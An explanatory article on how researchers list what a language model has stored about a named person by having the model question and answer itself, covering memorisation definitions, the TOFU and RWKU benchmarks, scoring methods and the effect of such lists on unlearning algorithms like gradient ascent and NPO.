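# Recovering what a language model has stored about a named entity from its own questions and answers

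## Stored facts, named entities and the reason to ask the model itself

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. Developers train it on very large collections of documents by adjusting its parameters, which are billions of numbers. In the process, the parameters come to store facts about people, places and works. A named entity is any such person, place or work with its own name, such as Marie Curie or Warsaw. Self-questioning is a way to list what a model has stored about an entity, given only the entity's name. The model writes questions about the entity, answers them from its parameters without using outside text, and checks the answers. The list consists of the question-answer pairs that pass the check.

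Much of the demand for such lists comes from privacy law. Someone who wants to see or delete what a model holds about them might first try the training data. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes a person who asked OpenAI in June 2023 for a copy of all the personal data it had used to train its models. OpenAI replied that its training data does not link information to identities and has no index like a search engine's. It searched for the person's email address and found nothing, but said that searching for a specific identifier would miss other mentions. OpenAI gave Canadian regulators a similar account of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), a person with a common name could learn only whether that name appears in the data. OpenAI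 also told the regulators that it could not feasibly remove a person's information from a trained model. Instead, it put the verified details on a blocklist for ChatGPT's outputs and filtered them out of future training runs.

The person concerned cannot supply the list either, because they cannot see which facts about their life the model has learned. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, point out that a deletion request can therefore omit facts the model holds and include facts it never learned. The remaining source is the model itself, which anyone with access can question.

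Researchers had for years tested language models on facts collected in advance. The LAMA probe, from *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), starts from a collection of known facts, many of them triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Marie Curie, birthplace, Warsaw). It turns each fact into a fill-in-the-blank statement and scores the model by how high it ranks the right word in a fixed vocabulary. A later probe called BEAR, which *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) describes, compares the probability of a statement containing the true object with the probabilities of versions containing plausible wrong ones. Both probes require the correct answers in advance, so they can't be used to discover facts the researcher doesn't already have. Self-talk, from *Unsupervised Commonsense Question Answering with Self-Talk* (2020), had the model ask and answer its own questions to gather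 background for a common-sense problem. The same basic method can be used to recover what a model has stored about an entity, although self-talk was not designed to make such an inventory.

### What counts as a stored fact

Kim and colleagues call a fact memorised if the model reproduces it when prompted and does so consistently across repeated random samples of its answer. This definition concerns only the model's behaviour and leaves open which training document, if any, taught it the fact. They give two reasons for this. First, deletion methods change what a model discloses, regardless of what it was trained on. Second, nobody can recover a fact's source without the training data. The usual tool, membership inference, tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data, and in the work they cite it does little better than chance on language models' pre-training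 data.

Research on verbatim copying offers a similar, older definition. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) call a string extractable if some prompt makes it the model's most likely continuation. They also define a stricter property, k-eidetic memorisation, which holds when an extractable string appears in at most k training documents. Anyone with access to the model can test whether a string is extractable, but counting the documents requires the training set. When they selected 1,800 suspicious outputs from GPT-2, a 2019 model, they needed help from its creators to confirm that over 600 were word-for-word training text.

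Other definitions of memorisation involve prompting the model with its training data. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), a string counts as memorised only if the model produces it when given the words that preceded it in training. For example, the model might complete "My phone number is" with "555-6789". The survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) calls this discoverable memorisation. Someone who starts with only a name cannot use this test because they don't have the preceding text.

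Carlini and colleagues also acknowledge a flaw in their definition. A prompt that tells the model to repeat a sentence makes any sentence extractable, so they kept their prompts short. Self-questioning has a milder form of the same weakness. If a model writes the question "Which Norwegian city was she born in?", the question already gives the country, so a later answer of "Norway" is poor evidence that the country was stored in the model's parameters.

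Whether a model has stored a claim is also separate from whether the claim is true. Take an invented novelist, Ingrid Solvane, born in Tromsø in 1961 to a nurse. Suppose the training data includes one web page with the wrong birth year and nothing about her mother or any prizes.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Stored** | "Born in Tromsø": the same answer every time. | "Born in 1964": the same answer every time, learned from the careless page. |
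| **Fabricated** | "Her mother was a nurse": a lucky guess. The next run makes her a librarian. | "She won a national book prize in 1998": the next run has a different prize and year. |

A fabrication is an answer that the model composes on the spot, with no stored fact behind it. An encyclopedia helps show whether an answer is correct (the table's columns) but not whether the model has stored it (the rows). Storage matters more for deletion, and Kim and colleagues deliberately include stable wrong answers because the model will keep giving them to users. Outside complaints tend to be about correctness. For example, the privacy group noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI over inaccurate personal data in ChatGPT, listed on noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* page. A wrong answer alone does not show whether the model stored the error or made it up when asked.

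Sorting the rows by consistency alone would count some inventions as stored facts. A model whose training data never included Solvane's name may still call her Norwegian every time, because the name sounds Norwegian. Models can be quite consistent in what they invent. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) first asked GPT-4 for 50 made-up authors without specifying any details. Most had birth years between 1970 and 1980, with a heavy concentration in 1975, and the book titles kept repeating the words "echoes", "shadows", "tides" and "whispers".

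### Greedy decoding and sampling

How consistent a model's answers look depends on how they are generated. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same question always gets the same answer. Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours likely tokens.

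If each answer is a single token, a model might give "Tromsø" a probability of 0.9 as Solvane's birthplace, and for her mother's job give "nurse" 0.4, "librarian" 0.35 and "baker" 0.25. Greedy decoding would always return "Tromsø" and "nurse", with no sign that the second answer is less certain. Random sampling can reveal the difference, because five samples would all be "Tromsø" about 59% of the time but all be "nurse" only about 1% of the time. A filter still needs some tolerance, since requiring unanimity would discard the birthplace in about two runs out of five.

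Greedy decoding and sampling are both useful for collecting a model's answers. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models*, use greedy decoding because it yields answers with fairly high probability under the model. Kim and colleagues use sampling to see whether an answer changes.

### Precision and recall

Ma and colleagues distinguish the target set, which is everything the model has stored about the entity, from the constructed set, which is what a procedure extracts from the model. Precision is the share of the constructed set that matches the target set, and recall is the share of the target set that the procedure recovers.

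Suppose the target set has 20 facts and a procedure returns 12 question-answer pairs. Six pairs match a target fact, but two of them match the same one, so they cover five facts. Precision is 6/12, or 0.50, and recall is 5/20, or 0.25. A filter then removes four non-matching pairs and, by mistake, one matching pair. Of the seven pairs left, five match, covering four facts. Precision rises to 0.71 and recall falls to 0.20, while the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, changes only slightly, from 0.33 to 0.31.

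Kim and colleagues use GPT-4o to decide what counts as a match and require both the attribute and its value to agree. When GPT-4o compared a target set with itself, the score was 0.983, so that is the practical ceiling. Because the rule is strict, a pair that gives only an author's birthplace can't match a target answer that gives the author's full name and birthplace in one sentence, so measured recall is lower than a reader would judge it.

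This scoring does not fully match the behavioural definition. A wrong answer that the model gives every time is a stored fact under the definition, but it lowers precision if it is missing from the target list. Precision against a list of taught facts therefore measures agreement with what researchers taught, which is close to what the model holds but not identical.

### TOFU and RWKU

Researchers can compute recall only if they know the full set of facts to be recovered, and the only sure way to know it is to train the model on those facts. The TOFU benchmark does this with 200 fictional authors. Maini and colleagues gave GPT-4 a birthplace, birth year, genre, parents' occupations and other details for each author, and had it write 20 question-answer pairs per author. Supplying these details stopped GPT-4 from repeatedly choosing 1975 as the birth year. The researchers then fine-tuned models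 on the pairs, meaning they continued training finished models on this small dataset.

They measured the effect with ROUGE-L recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the same order in the model's answer. For Llama-2-7B, which has seven billion parameters, the score rose from 0.36 to 0.98. The model could have known nothing about these people at the start, so the initial 0.36 is presumably due to full-sentence answers repeating much of the question. The smaller Phi-1.5 reached only 0.87, so the list of taught pairs somewhat overstates what that model has stored.

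*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for deletion research on language models, but TOFU's fictional authors are taught by fine-tuning. Ma and colleagues found that deletion methods remove entities taught this way more easily than entities from a model's original training, which suggests that the two are stored differently in the parameters. A procedure that recovers TOFU authors well might therefore do better or worse on a real person.

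*RWKU* (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning), by Jin, Cao and colleagues, takes names from a public ranking of the most famous people of all time and keeps the 200 with the most-viewed Wikipedia pages. The researchers supply only a name and the original model, with no text to delete or protect, and have the model write its own training text about the person. To test deletion, they had GPT-4 write questions from Wikipedia passages and kept those that LLaMA3 8B answered correctly. This gave 13,131 test items: 3,268 fill-in-the-blank items, 2,879 plain questions and 6,984 adversarial ones, which use tricks such as role play or another language to draw the answer out. Another 11,379 items cover neighbouring facts that deletion should leave alone. If facts about Stephen King are deleted, for example, the model should no longer name the author of *The Shining*, but it should still name the actor who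 plays Jack Torrance in the film.

These items are a skewed sample of the target set. They all come from Wikipedia, so they largely omit the false facts a model has stored and anything it learned elsewhere. The filter also reflects only one model. Before any deletion, the chat version of LLaMA3 8B scored 76 out of 100 on the plain questions in Jin and colleagues' tests, while the older Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 0.52 out of 1 when Kim and colleagues ran it on ten of the people. The comparison is rough because the samples of people differ, but a question set vetted on one model is not a list of what another has stored, and nobody can compute recall for the people in RWKU.

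### Unlearning and its scores

Researchers built most self-questioning procedures to supply examples for unlearning, which is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model. The examples used in unlearning are called the forget set, and they can be constructed. Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters to make the right answer more probable. The simplest unlearning algorithm, gradient ascent, adjusts them in the opposite direction on the forget set.

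The trouble is that it does not know when to stop. As Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, show, the push stays about as strong after the answer has gone, and the model soon produces gibberish. Their alternative, negative preference optimisation or NPO, minimises

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right)$$

averaged over the forget set, where $r$ is the answer's current probability divided by its original one and $\beta$ is a constant. The force of each update is then that of gradient ascent multiplied by $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$. This factor equals 1 at the start. With $\beta = 1$, it is down to about 0.02 once the answer has fallen to a hundredth of its original probability, so the algorithm mostly leaves forgotten answers alone. Many methods also do ordinary training on a retain set, a collection of facts the model should keep.

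Later work reuses two scores from Maini and colleagues. The first, forget quality, compares the unlearned model with a reference model that was never trained on the forget set. For each forget-set question, they divide the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a reworded right one, each adjusted for length. They then use a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to check whether the ratios from the two models could come from the same distribution. Forget quality is the test's p-value, and higher is better because a high value means the test found no significant difference between the models. In the original experiments, none of the four methods scored above 0.05 when the task was to forget two authors. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) later reported 0.99 on the same task.

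The p-value also depends on the number of questions in the test. With 400 questions, Maini and colleagues got about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ for a model that had forgotten nothing. Ma and colleagues, who test one author and 20 questions at a time, report 0.03 for their untouched model. A forget quality of 0.1 is therefore much weaker evidence of forgetting in the single-author test than in the larger one.

The other score, model utility, is the harmonic mean of nine results, which come from applying three measures to each of the retained authors, real authors and general world facts. A single very low result reduces a harmonic mean much more than an ordinary average. For example, eight results of 0.8 and one of 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.71 but a harmonic mean of 0.08.

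Kim and colleagues used TOFU to show what happens when the forget set doesn't match what the model has learned. To imitate low recall, they taught Llama-2-7B-Chat ten facts about each of 20 authors, then used gradient ascent to remove only five per author. After 60 steps, the average probability of the requested answers had dropped from 0.995 to 0.312. The five omitted facts stood at 0.624, close to the 0.658 for authors outside the forget set, so the forgetting had not spread to other facts about the same author. To imitate low precision, they added to the forget set five facts per author that the model had never learned. The requested answers ended at a similar probability, 0.292, but the probability of correct answers about the other authors fell to 0.412, compared with 0.658 in the first experiment.

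## Self-generated questions, greedy answers and five yes-or-no checks

Kim and colleagues put the errors into their forget sets on purpose, but someone who builds a forget set from a name alone can't tell in advance how many stored facts it will miss or how many fabrications it will contain. At the computational linguistics conference COLING in January 2025, Ma and colleagues presented a simple way to build one through self-questioning, in which the model judges each of its question-answer pairs five times. *From Anchors to Supervision* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this procedure DirectQA and uses it for comparison.

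Ma and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Phi-1.5 after fine-tuning both models on the 200 invented authors in TOFU. For each of 20 target authors, they compared the constructed set with the 20 question-answer pairs taught about that author, then averaged the results.

### From a name to a list of pairs

The first prompt tells the model to act as an information assistant for people who want to learn about an author. It asks for a set number of questions on "details about the author that users may find important". Each question must use the author's name instead of a pronoun. The prompt also includes worked examples (few-shot prompting) and ends with the target's name.

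This wording steers the model towards obvious questions. Questions about birthplace, genre and awards suit almost any author, so a model can write them for a name that never appeared in its training data. A question is therefore no evidence that the model has stored an answer. The worked examples probably narrow the range further, since models tend to copy the pattern of examples they are given. If a novelist's one unusual trait is beekeeping, the model may never write a question about it.

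A program then removes repeated questions and any question that does not contain the entity's name. Requiring the name keeps the questions on topic, but it also removes some useful ones, such as a question about a novel that gives its title but not the novelist's name. The model answers the remaining questions by greedy decoding.

For the check, the model is told to judge from its internal knowledge whether a statement about the person is correct. The prompt again includes some worked examples, and the model chooses between two lettered options, yes and no. Ma and colleagues repeat the check five times, shuffling the order of the options, and keep the pair only if the model answers yes every time.

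The invented novelist Ingrid Solvane, whose birthplace and wrong birth year the model has stored, can show how the steps fit together. A run might go like this:

| Question the model writes | Greedy answer | Five checks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where was Ingrid Solvane born? | Tromsø | yes, yes, yes, yes, yes | Kept |
| In what year was Ingrid Solvane born? | 1964 | yes, yes, yes, yes, yes | Kept |
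| What did Ingrid Solvane's mother do for a living? | She was a nurse | yes, yes, yes, yes, yes | Kept |
| Which prize did Ingrid Solvane win in 1998? | A national book prize | yes, no, yes, yes, no | Dropped by the checks |
| Where was Ingrid Solvane born? | – | – | Dropped as a repeat |
| What themes run through her novels? | – | – | Dropped for lack of the name |

Three pairs survive: the two stored facts and the lucky guess about the nurse.

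The guess passes the check because the check shows the model one plausible statement and asks whether it is correct, and a model with no information about the mother may well answer yes. The check never asks the original question again. Several random samples of the answer might have included a librarian or a baker, a sign that the model was guessing.

The prize fails because the order of the options is shuffled. Suppose both "no" answers came when "no" was listed first. A model that favours the first option would have answered "yes" all five times if "yes" had always been listed first.

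### How much five approvals are worth

If the model answers yes to each check independently with probability $p$, a pair passes all five with probability $p^5$. A model that answers at random, with $p = 0.5$, passes 1 pair in 32, or about 3%. A model that answers yes 90% of the time regardless of content passes 59%.

These two filters are equally useless, although the first rejects far more pairs than the second. If 50 of 100 candidate pairs are stored facts and 50 are fabrications, the random model keeps about three pairs and the agreeable one about 59. In both cases, half of the remaining pairs are fabrications on average. The agreeable model also discards 41% of the stored facts without reducing the share of fabrications. A high rejection rate alone therefore doesn't show that a filter works.

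The filter helps only if the model answers yes more often to checks on stored facts than to checks on fabrications. If it answers yes to 95% of checks on stored facts and 60% of checks on fabrications, about 39 stored facts and four fabrications survive, which gives a precision of 0.91, compared with 0.61 after a single check. If it answers yes to 90% of checks on fabrications, about 30 of them survive alongside the 39 stored facts, and precision is only 0.57.

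All of this assumes that the five checks are independent, which is doubtful. Two options have only two possible orders. Under greedy decoding, five checks with the same worked examples therefore contain at most two different tests. If the order is random each time, both orders turn up in 15 out of 16 sets of five checks. The filter then behaves almost exactly like a rule that the model must approve the pair in both orders:

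- A pair that the model approves in both orders always passes.
- A pair that it approves in only one order passes once in 32 times, when all five shuffles happen to give that order.
- A pair that it rejects in both orders never passes.

This rule still catches a pure preference for the first option, but it doesn't catch a general tendency to agree, no matter how often the check is repeated.

Greedy and sampled checks also have different thresholds. If "yes" has a probability of 0.9 in both orders, sampling would pass the pair 59% of the time and greedy decoding would pass it every time. Always passing such a pair is good if the answer is a stored fact but bad if it is a fabrication. If "yes" has a probability of 0.45, greedy decoding always rejects the pair, while sampling passes it about 2% of the time. The five sampled answers are drawn separately but from the same parameters, so a mistaken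 belief about Solvane will push them all in the same direction.

Ma and colleagues do not report which kind of decoding they used for the checks, how many pairs the filter rejects, or how many of the pairs it keeps are true. We therefore cannot tell from their results whether the filter removed most of the fabrications or hardly any.

The paper's unlearning evaluation used five altered, wrong answers for every taught question. Running those through the filter would have shown how often the model approves a wrong question-answer pair, although an altered answer is not quite the same as one the model invents itself.

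They used the altered answers in another test that bears indirectly on the filter. For each taught question, they compared the probability of a reworded correct answer with the probabilities of the five wrong ones, each adjusted for length. Before any unlearning, Llama-2 gave the correct answer the highest adjusted probability only 65.5% of the time, compared with 17% by chance. Yet when they asked it the taught questions, its answers had a ROUGE score of 0.979 against the taught ones. It was much better at reciting the facts than at identifying them in new wording. Part of the gap may come from the wrong answers keeping more of the taught phrasing, but the result is still a reason for caution about a filter that relies on the same model to identify its own mistakes.

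Errors got through in one example published by Li and colleagues, which lists what DirectQA recovered about a TOFU author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. His parents are a florist and a game developer, and the recovered pairs include both jobs but wrongly add accountant. The model was taught that his genre is French literature, but the pairs give his subject as Arabic culture and Middle Eastern landscapes, which is what a guess from his name would produce.

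### Scoring a set against the taught facts

Ma and colleagues measure how much of the target set a constructed set contains with a score they call knowledge coverage. It relies on BERTScore, which compares two texts by turning each token into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, matching similar tokens and averaging the similarities. Write $B(i,k)$ for the BERTScore between constructed pair $i$ and target pair $k$. Each constructed pair first goes to the target pair it most resembles:

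$$n(i)=\arg\max_{k} B(i,k)$$

Each target pair then takes the best score among the constructed pairs that went to it, or zero if none did:

$$M(k)=\max_{i:\,n(i)=k} B(i,k)$$

Knowledge coverage is the average of these values over the target set $S_T$:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{1}{|S_T|}\sum_{k\in S_T}M(k)$$

A constructed set identical to the target set scores 1. Each constructed pair can count towards only one target pair, so ten pairs can score at most 0.5 against a target set of 20.

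BERTScore's weakness is that it measures how similar two texts are, and a wrong answer can be very similar to the right one. Suppose researchers teach a model to answer "Where was Ingrid Solvane born?" with "Ingrid Solvane was born in Tromsø, Norway". If the model later generates the same question and answer but with Bergen in place of Tromsø, 11 of the 12 words still match. The mismatched word is the one that makes the answer wrong, but because Bergen and Tromsø are both Norwegian cities, even that word may get a fairly high similarity score.

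A small example with made-up scores shows how far this can go. The target set has four pairs, on Solvane's birthplace, birth year, genre and first novel. The model constructs three:

| Constructed pair | Most similar target pair | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Born in Bergen (wrong) | Birthplace | 0.90 |
| Home town is Tromsø (right, in new wording) | Birthplace | 0.70 |
| Mother was a nurse (not in the target set) | Birth year | 0.50 |

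The birthplace scores 0.90 from the wrong pair, the birth year scores 0.50 from a pair on another subject, and the other two score 0. Coverage is 1.40/4, or 0.35. The only correct pair contributes nothing because a wrong pair scored higher.

Extra pairs can't lower the score either. Each new pair, even a fabricated one, either raises coverage by improving some target pair's best match or has no effect. Coverage is therefore a generous form of recall and does not measure precision.

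Ma and colleagues posted five versions of the paper between June and December 2024, and an early one reported two figures that knowledge coverage later replaced. The average constructed pair had a BERTScore of 0.66 with its closest target pair. These closest matches fell on only 45% of the target pairs, or nine out of 20, whereas 20 random matches would hit about 13 different pairs. The shortfall suggests that the model kept asking about the same few subjects in different words, although a few generically worded target pairs could also have drawn a disproportionate number of matches.

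### Diminishing returns from more questions

Ma and colleagues addressed this by repeating the procedure until they had enough surviving pairs for each author, and recorded the average number of rounds this took. The last column below shows the gain in coverage since the previous row divided by the number of extra rounds.

| Pairs kept | Average rounds | Knowledge coverage | Gain per extra round |
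|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.209 | 0.209 |
| 20 | 6.45 | 0.307 | 0.018 |
| 30 | 17.35 | 0.366 | 0.005 |
| 40 | 35.75 | 0.415 | 0.003 |

The first ten pairs took one round, the next ten took more than five further rounds, and going from 30 pairs to 40 took over 18. Later pairs also added less coverage, with the first ten raising it by 0.209 and the last ten by 0.049, even though a bad pair never lowers the score.

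The rounds could slow down because the model repeats questions, which the program then removes, or because it moves on to more obscure questions whose answers fail the checks. Ma and colleagues do not report how many pairs dropped out at each step, so the figures do not distinguish between these causes. Repetition seems more likely. Every round uses the same prompt, which asks for the author's main information, so the most obvious questions will keep coming back.

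Over this range, each doubling of the number of rounds adds roughly 0.04 to coverage. At that pace, reaching a coverage of 0.8 would take on the order of 10,000 rounds per author. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, and the true curve might flatten sooner, but it gives an idea of how little running more rounds helps when the prompt is fixed.

The missing facts are in the model. When Ma and colleagues asked it the original taught questions, its answers matched the taught ones almost word for word. BERTScore will have given some correct pairs low scores for unfamiliar wording, so true recall may be somewhat better than the coverage figures. But much of the shortfall must come from questions the model never generated, which later filtering cannot add.

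### Unlearning with the constructed pairs

Ma and colleagues then tested what the constructed sets were worth in use. They ran five unlearning algorithms twice for each author, once with the 20 taught pairs as the forget set and once with 20 pairs that the model had written itself. Two of the algorithms were gradient ascent and NPO, the latter with ordinary training on a retain set. The other three were:

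- gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set;
- KL minimisation, which combines gradient ascent with a penalty for any change in the model's predictions on the retain set;
- preference optimisation, which trains the model to prefer a refusal such as "I don't know" to its original answer, again with ordinary training on the retain set.

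The retain set consisted of general-knowledge questions from the quiz collection TriviaQA that both models could already answer. These are the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, with the taught pairs first in each column and the constructed pairs second:

| Algorithm | Forget quality | Probability of the taught answers | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before unlearning) | 0.030 | 0.991 | 0.635 |
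| Gradient ascent | 0.174 / 0.101 | 0.001 / 0.041 | 0.569 / 0.528 |
| Gradient difference | 0.360 / 0.118 | 0.124 / 0.114 | 0.680 / 0.552 |
| KL minimisation | 0.243 / 0.101 | 0.000 / 0.044 | 0.555 / 0.532 |
| Preference optimisation | 0.298 / 0.277 | 0.349 / 0.376 | 0.721 / 0.731 |
| NPO with a retain set | 0.525 / 0.088 | 0.034 / 0.508 | 0.611 / 0.526 |

Forget quality is lower with the constructed pairs for all five algorithms. The drop is largest for NPO, from 0.5253 to 0.0875, and moves it from the best result in the column to the worst. The drop is nearly the same on Phi-1.5, from 0.5104 to 0.0794.

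Forget quality is a p-value, so the size of this difference is hard to judge. It comes from a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With 20 questions per model, a gap of 9/20 gives a p-value of 0.03, a gap of 8/20 gives 0.08 and a gap of 5/20 gives 0.57. By this comparison, which is only rough because the published figures are averages over 20 authors, NPO with the constructed pairs changed the gap from its starting value by about 1/20, or one question.

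NPO is probably worst affected because it stops training against the listed answers once they have become improbable, which leaves facts outside the forget set mostly unchanged. With the constructed pairs, the taught answers kept an average probability of 0.508. Ma and colleagues similarly suggest that the algorithm acts mainly on the forget set and too little on the rest of the entity.

Gradient ascent seems to work better, because it lowered the probability of the taught answers to 0.041 even though the constructed pairs covered less than a third of them by the researchers' score. Much of this drop is probably general damage to the model. For the other TOFU authors, whom the model was not meant to forget, Ma and colleagues found that the average probability of correct answers fell from 0.991 to 0.783 after gradient ascent on the taught pairs and to 0.477 after gradient ascent on the constructed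 pairs. With gradient difference, it fell to 0.944 and 0.714 respectively. An algorithm that also erases knowledge outside the forget set can therefore make an incomplete set look adequate.

One would expect that extra damage if the constructed sets contained facts the model had never learned. Kim and colleagues compared the directions in which memorised and unseen facts push the model's parameters during gradient ascent. The directions for memorised facts had little to do with the model's knowledge of other authors, while those for unseen facts overlapped with it much more. But in Ma and colleagues' results, KL minimisation and NPO preserved knowledge of the other authors about equally well whichever forget set the researchers used.

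The choice of forget set makes little difference to preference optimisation, but the reason is less encouraging. Ma and colleagues conclude that the algorithm makes refusals more likely without really removing the facts. After training, the model's answers about the target author shared almost no words with the taught answers (ROUGE scores of 0.015 and 0.038), yet the taught answers still had probabilities of 0.349 and 0.376. The refusals also spread to questions about the other TOFU authors, where ROUGE fell from 0.984 to 0.080 with the taught pairs and 0.140 with the constructed ones, while the probability of the correct answers stayed above 0.7. The model had apparently learned to decline questions about invented authors in general.

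All the results in the table come from the first peak in forget quality. Finding that peak requires the taught pairs and a reference model that never saw the author. Someone unlearning a real person would have neither, so they would have to choose a stopping point another way.

### Better pairs and larger sets

To see whether the constructed pairs themselves were at fault, Ma and colleagues replaced some of them with taught pairs while keeping the set at 20. Coverage rose as follows:

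| Share of pairs replaced | Knowledge coverage |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.314 |
| 25% | 0.448 |
| 50% | 0.599 |
| 75% | 0.786 |
| 100% | 1.000 |

Much of this rise is automatic, since a taught pair matches itself perfectly. With half the pairs replaced, the ten taught pairs account for 0.50 of the coverage and the ten constructed ones add only 0.10. The change in forget quality is more informative. It improved along with coverage for most of the algorithms, while model utility stayed about the same. All the sets were the same size, so the improvement must come from their contents.

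Ma and colleagues attribute the improvement to coverage, but the experiment can't show whether recall or precision matters more, because both rise at the same time. Each replacement adds a fact the model was taught and removes a pair that may have been a fabrication or a duplicate.

An experiment in the early version of the paper comes closer to isolating recall. The researchers built forget sets entirely from taught pairs, so precision was perfect, and varied only how many of an author's pairs they included. Most algorithms forgot more of the author as the share increased, but NPO with a retain set succeeded only once the forget set held more than half of the author's pairs. Missing facts are therefore enough to make it fail, even without fabrications in the forget set. Kim and colleagues' low-recall experiment also suggests this.

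The constructed sets fall well short of this standard. Even the 40-pair sets, which took almost 36 rounds of questioning per author, had a coverage of only 0.415. The comparison with the one-half mark is loose because the two measures differ, but the coverage score gives credit for wrong answers, so the true shortfall is more likely to be larger than smaller.

Ma and colleagues conclude that researchers need more precise ways of questioning the model, and unlearning algorithms whose effect spreads from the listed facts to the rest of the entity. Such an algorithm would make an incomplete list less of a problem. It would also need some way of recognising which facts fall outside the entity, because a novelist's birthplace is also a fact about a town. The refusals that spread to every TOFU author show how easily an effect can spread too far.

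Enlarging the constructed sets gradually improved forget quality for all five algorithms but reduced model utility for all except preference optimisation. Ma and colleagues conclude that enlarging the set is an ineffective way to raise coverage and harms the model's general ability.

In this experiment, larger sets of pairs also meant longer training. The researchers trained with two pairs per update and made six passes through each set, so a full run made 30 updates to the model's parameters with ten pairs and 120 with 40 pairs. The longer training could account for some of the extra forgetting and some of the damage. In the replacement experiment, a full run made 60 updates whatever the mix of pairs, so its evidence for using better pairs is stronger than this experiment's evidence about using more pairs.

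## Open-ended questions and free text about a person

Ma and colleagues treat each answer as possibly wrong, though their checks may be weak. A looser method is to have the model write at length about a person and then train on whatever it writes. Jin and colleagues made the forget sets for RWKU this way.

### The biographies in RWKU

The prompt opens with a one-sentence introduction, for example that Stephen King is an American author known as the "King of Horror". The prompt then includes the line "You know Stephen King very well" and a request for a short biography. The introduction makes clear which person is meant. A language model condenses it from Wikipedia, and it is the only outside text in the process. The biographies serve as the forget set, and Jin and colleagues describe no step that checks or filters them.

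For another unlearning algorithm they needed false biographies, so they told the model "You don't know Stephen King at all" and asked it to make one up. The two prompts should produce very different texts for someone as famous as King, but both might well produce made-up text for a person the model has never encountered. This is because the first prompt doesn't give the model the option of saying that it doesn't know.

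Even the texts about King contain errors. Both biographies that Jin and colleagues print give his correct date and place of birth. They also say he grew up in Bangor, Maine, although one of RWKU's test questions places his elementary school in Durham. His novel *Carrie* came out in 1974, but one biography dates it to 1973, and a question the model wrote separately calls it a 1977 novel.

The model gave Bangor twice, so it could be a stored error, though two samples are weak evidence. The two dates for *Carrie* contradict each other, so at least one of them is probably a fabrication. Nothing in the prose distinguishes these claims from the correct birth date. Once a sentence begins "King's breakthrough came in", the model has to give a year, whether or not it has stored one. To sort the claims, someone would have to extract each one and ask the model about it separately. Kim and colleagues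 also object that unstructured text makes it hard to isolate what the model has memorised.

Free text also affects the training, because gradient ascent lowers the probability of every word in a biography. Each word of a stock phrase about captivating readers counts as much as each word of King's birthplace.

Despite all this, the model's own biographies compared well with Wikipedia text as a forget set. The table gives Jin and colleagues' results for gradient ascent, averaged over 100 people. Scores range from 0 to 100. A good result is a low score on the person and a high score on neighbouring facts.

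| Forget set | LLaMA3 8B: the person | LLaMA3 8B: neighbouring facts | Phi-3 Mini: the person | Phi-3 Mini: neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before unlearning) | 79.6 | 90.7 | 51.8 | 58.3 |
| Wikipedia text | 41.4 | 68.1 | 42.2 | 54.6 |
| Model's own biographies | 41.9 | 79.0 | 21.6 | 50.2 |

On LLaMA3, the biographies removed about as much as the Wikipedia text and did less damage to neighbouring facts. On Phi-3, they removed far more but did slightly more damage. Jin and colleagues suggest that the model's own text is closer to what it has stored, while the Wikipedia text includes much irrelevant material. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the source of the text, because the Wikipedia set was also smaller and got four training passes instead of three.

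RWKU's test questions are separate from its model-written training text and follow much stricter rules. GPT-4 wrote them from Wikipedia, with instructions to avoid open-ended questions and give each question a single short answer. Later papers use the name RWKU for both the test questions and the training text. Kim and colleagues also use "RWKU-style" for forget sets that consist of question-answer pairs written by the target model, rather than biographies.

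### Open-ended and factual questions

Kim and colleagues give example questions from these pairs about Jaime Vasquez, one of TOFU's invented authors. One begins "Can you summarize Jaime Vasquez's writing style?" and also asks about his settings and characters. An example from their own procedure is "What is the profession of Jaime Vasquez's father?"

TOFU taught the model that the father is a chef. If the model were only guessing, repeated samples might include "lawyer" or "teacher", which contradict "chef".

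Answers about writing style rarely conflict so clearly. One sample might call the prose gritty and precise and the next atmospheric and humane, but both could be true. A model that knows only that Vasquez writes true crime could produce either answer, and could safely add that he researches his cases carefully. The TOFU training data did include the claim that his books are meticulously researched, so this guess would match the target set even if the model had not stored that fact.

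Comparing the wording of the samples doesn't help. If a model gives each token of a 100-token answer a probability of 0.8, it will repeat that exact answer about twice in ten billion attempts. A person or another model has to judge whether two long answers mean the same thing, and vague answers are easy to reconcile.

Open-ended questions reach some things that questions about names, dates and jobs miss. About half of TOFU's 20 training pairs about Vasquez are open-ended, such as how his Chilean heritage influences his stories and what critics think of his books. But the RWKU-style sets recovered little of either the open-ended or the factual material. With 200 pairs per author, Kim and colleagues measured a precision of 0.258 and a recall of 0.158.

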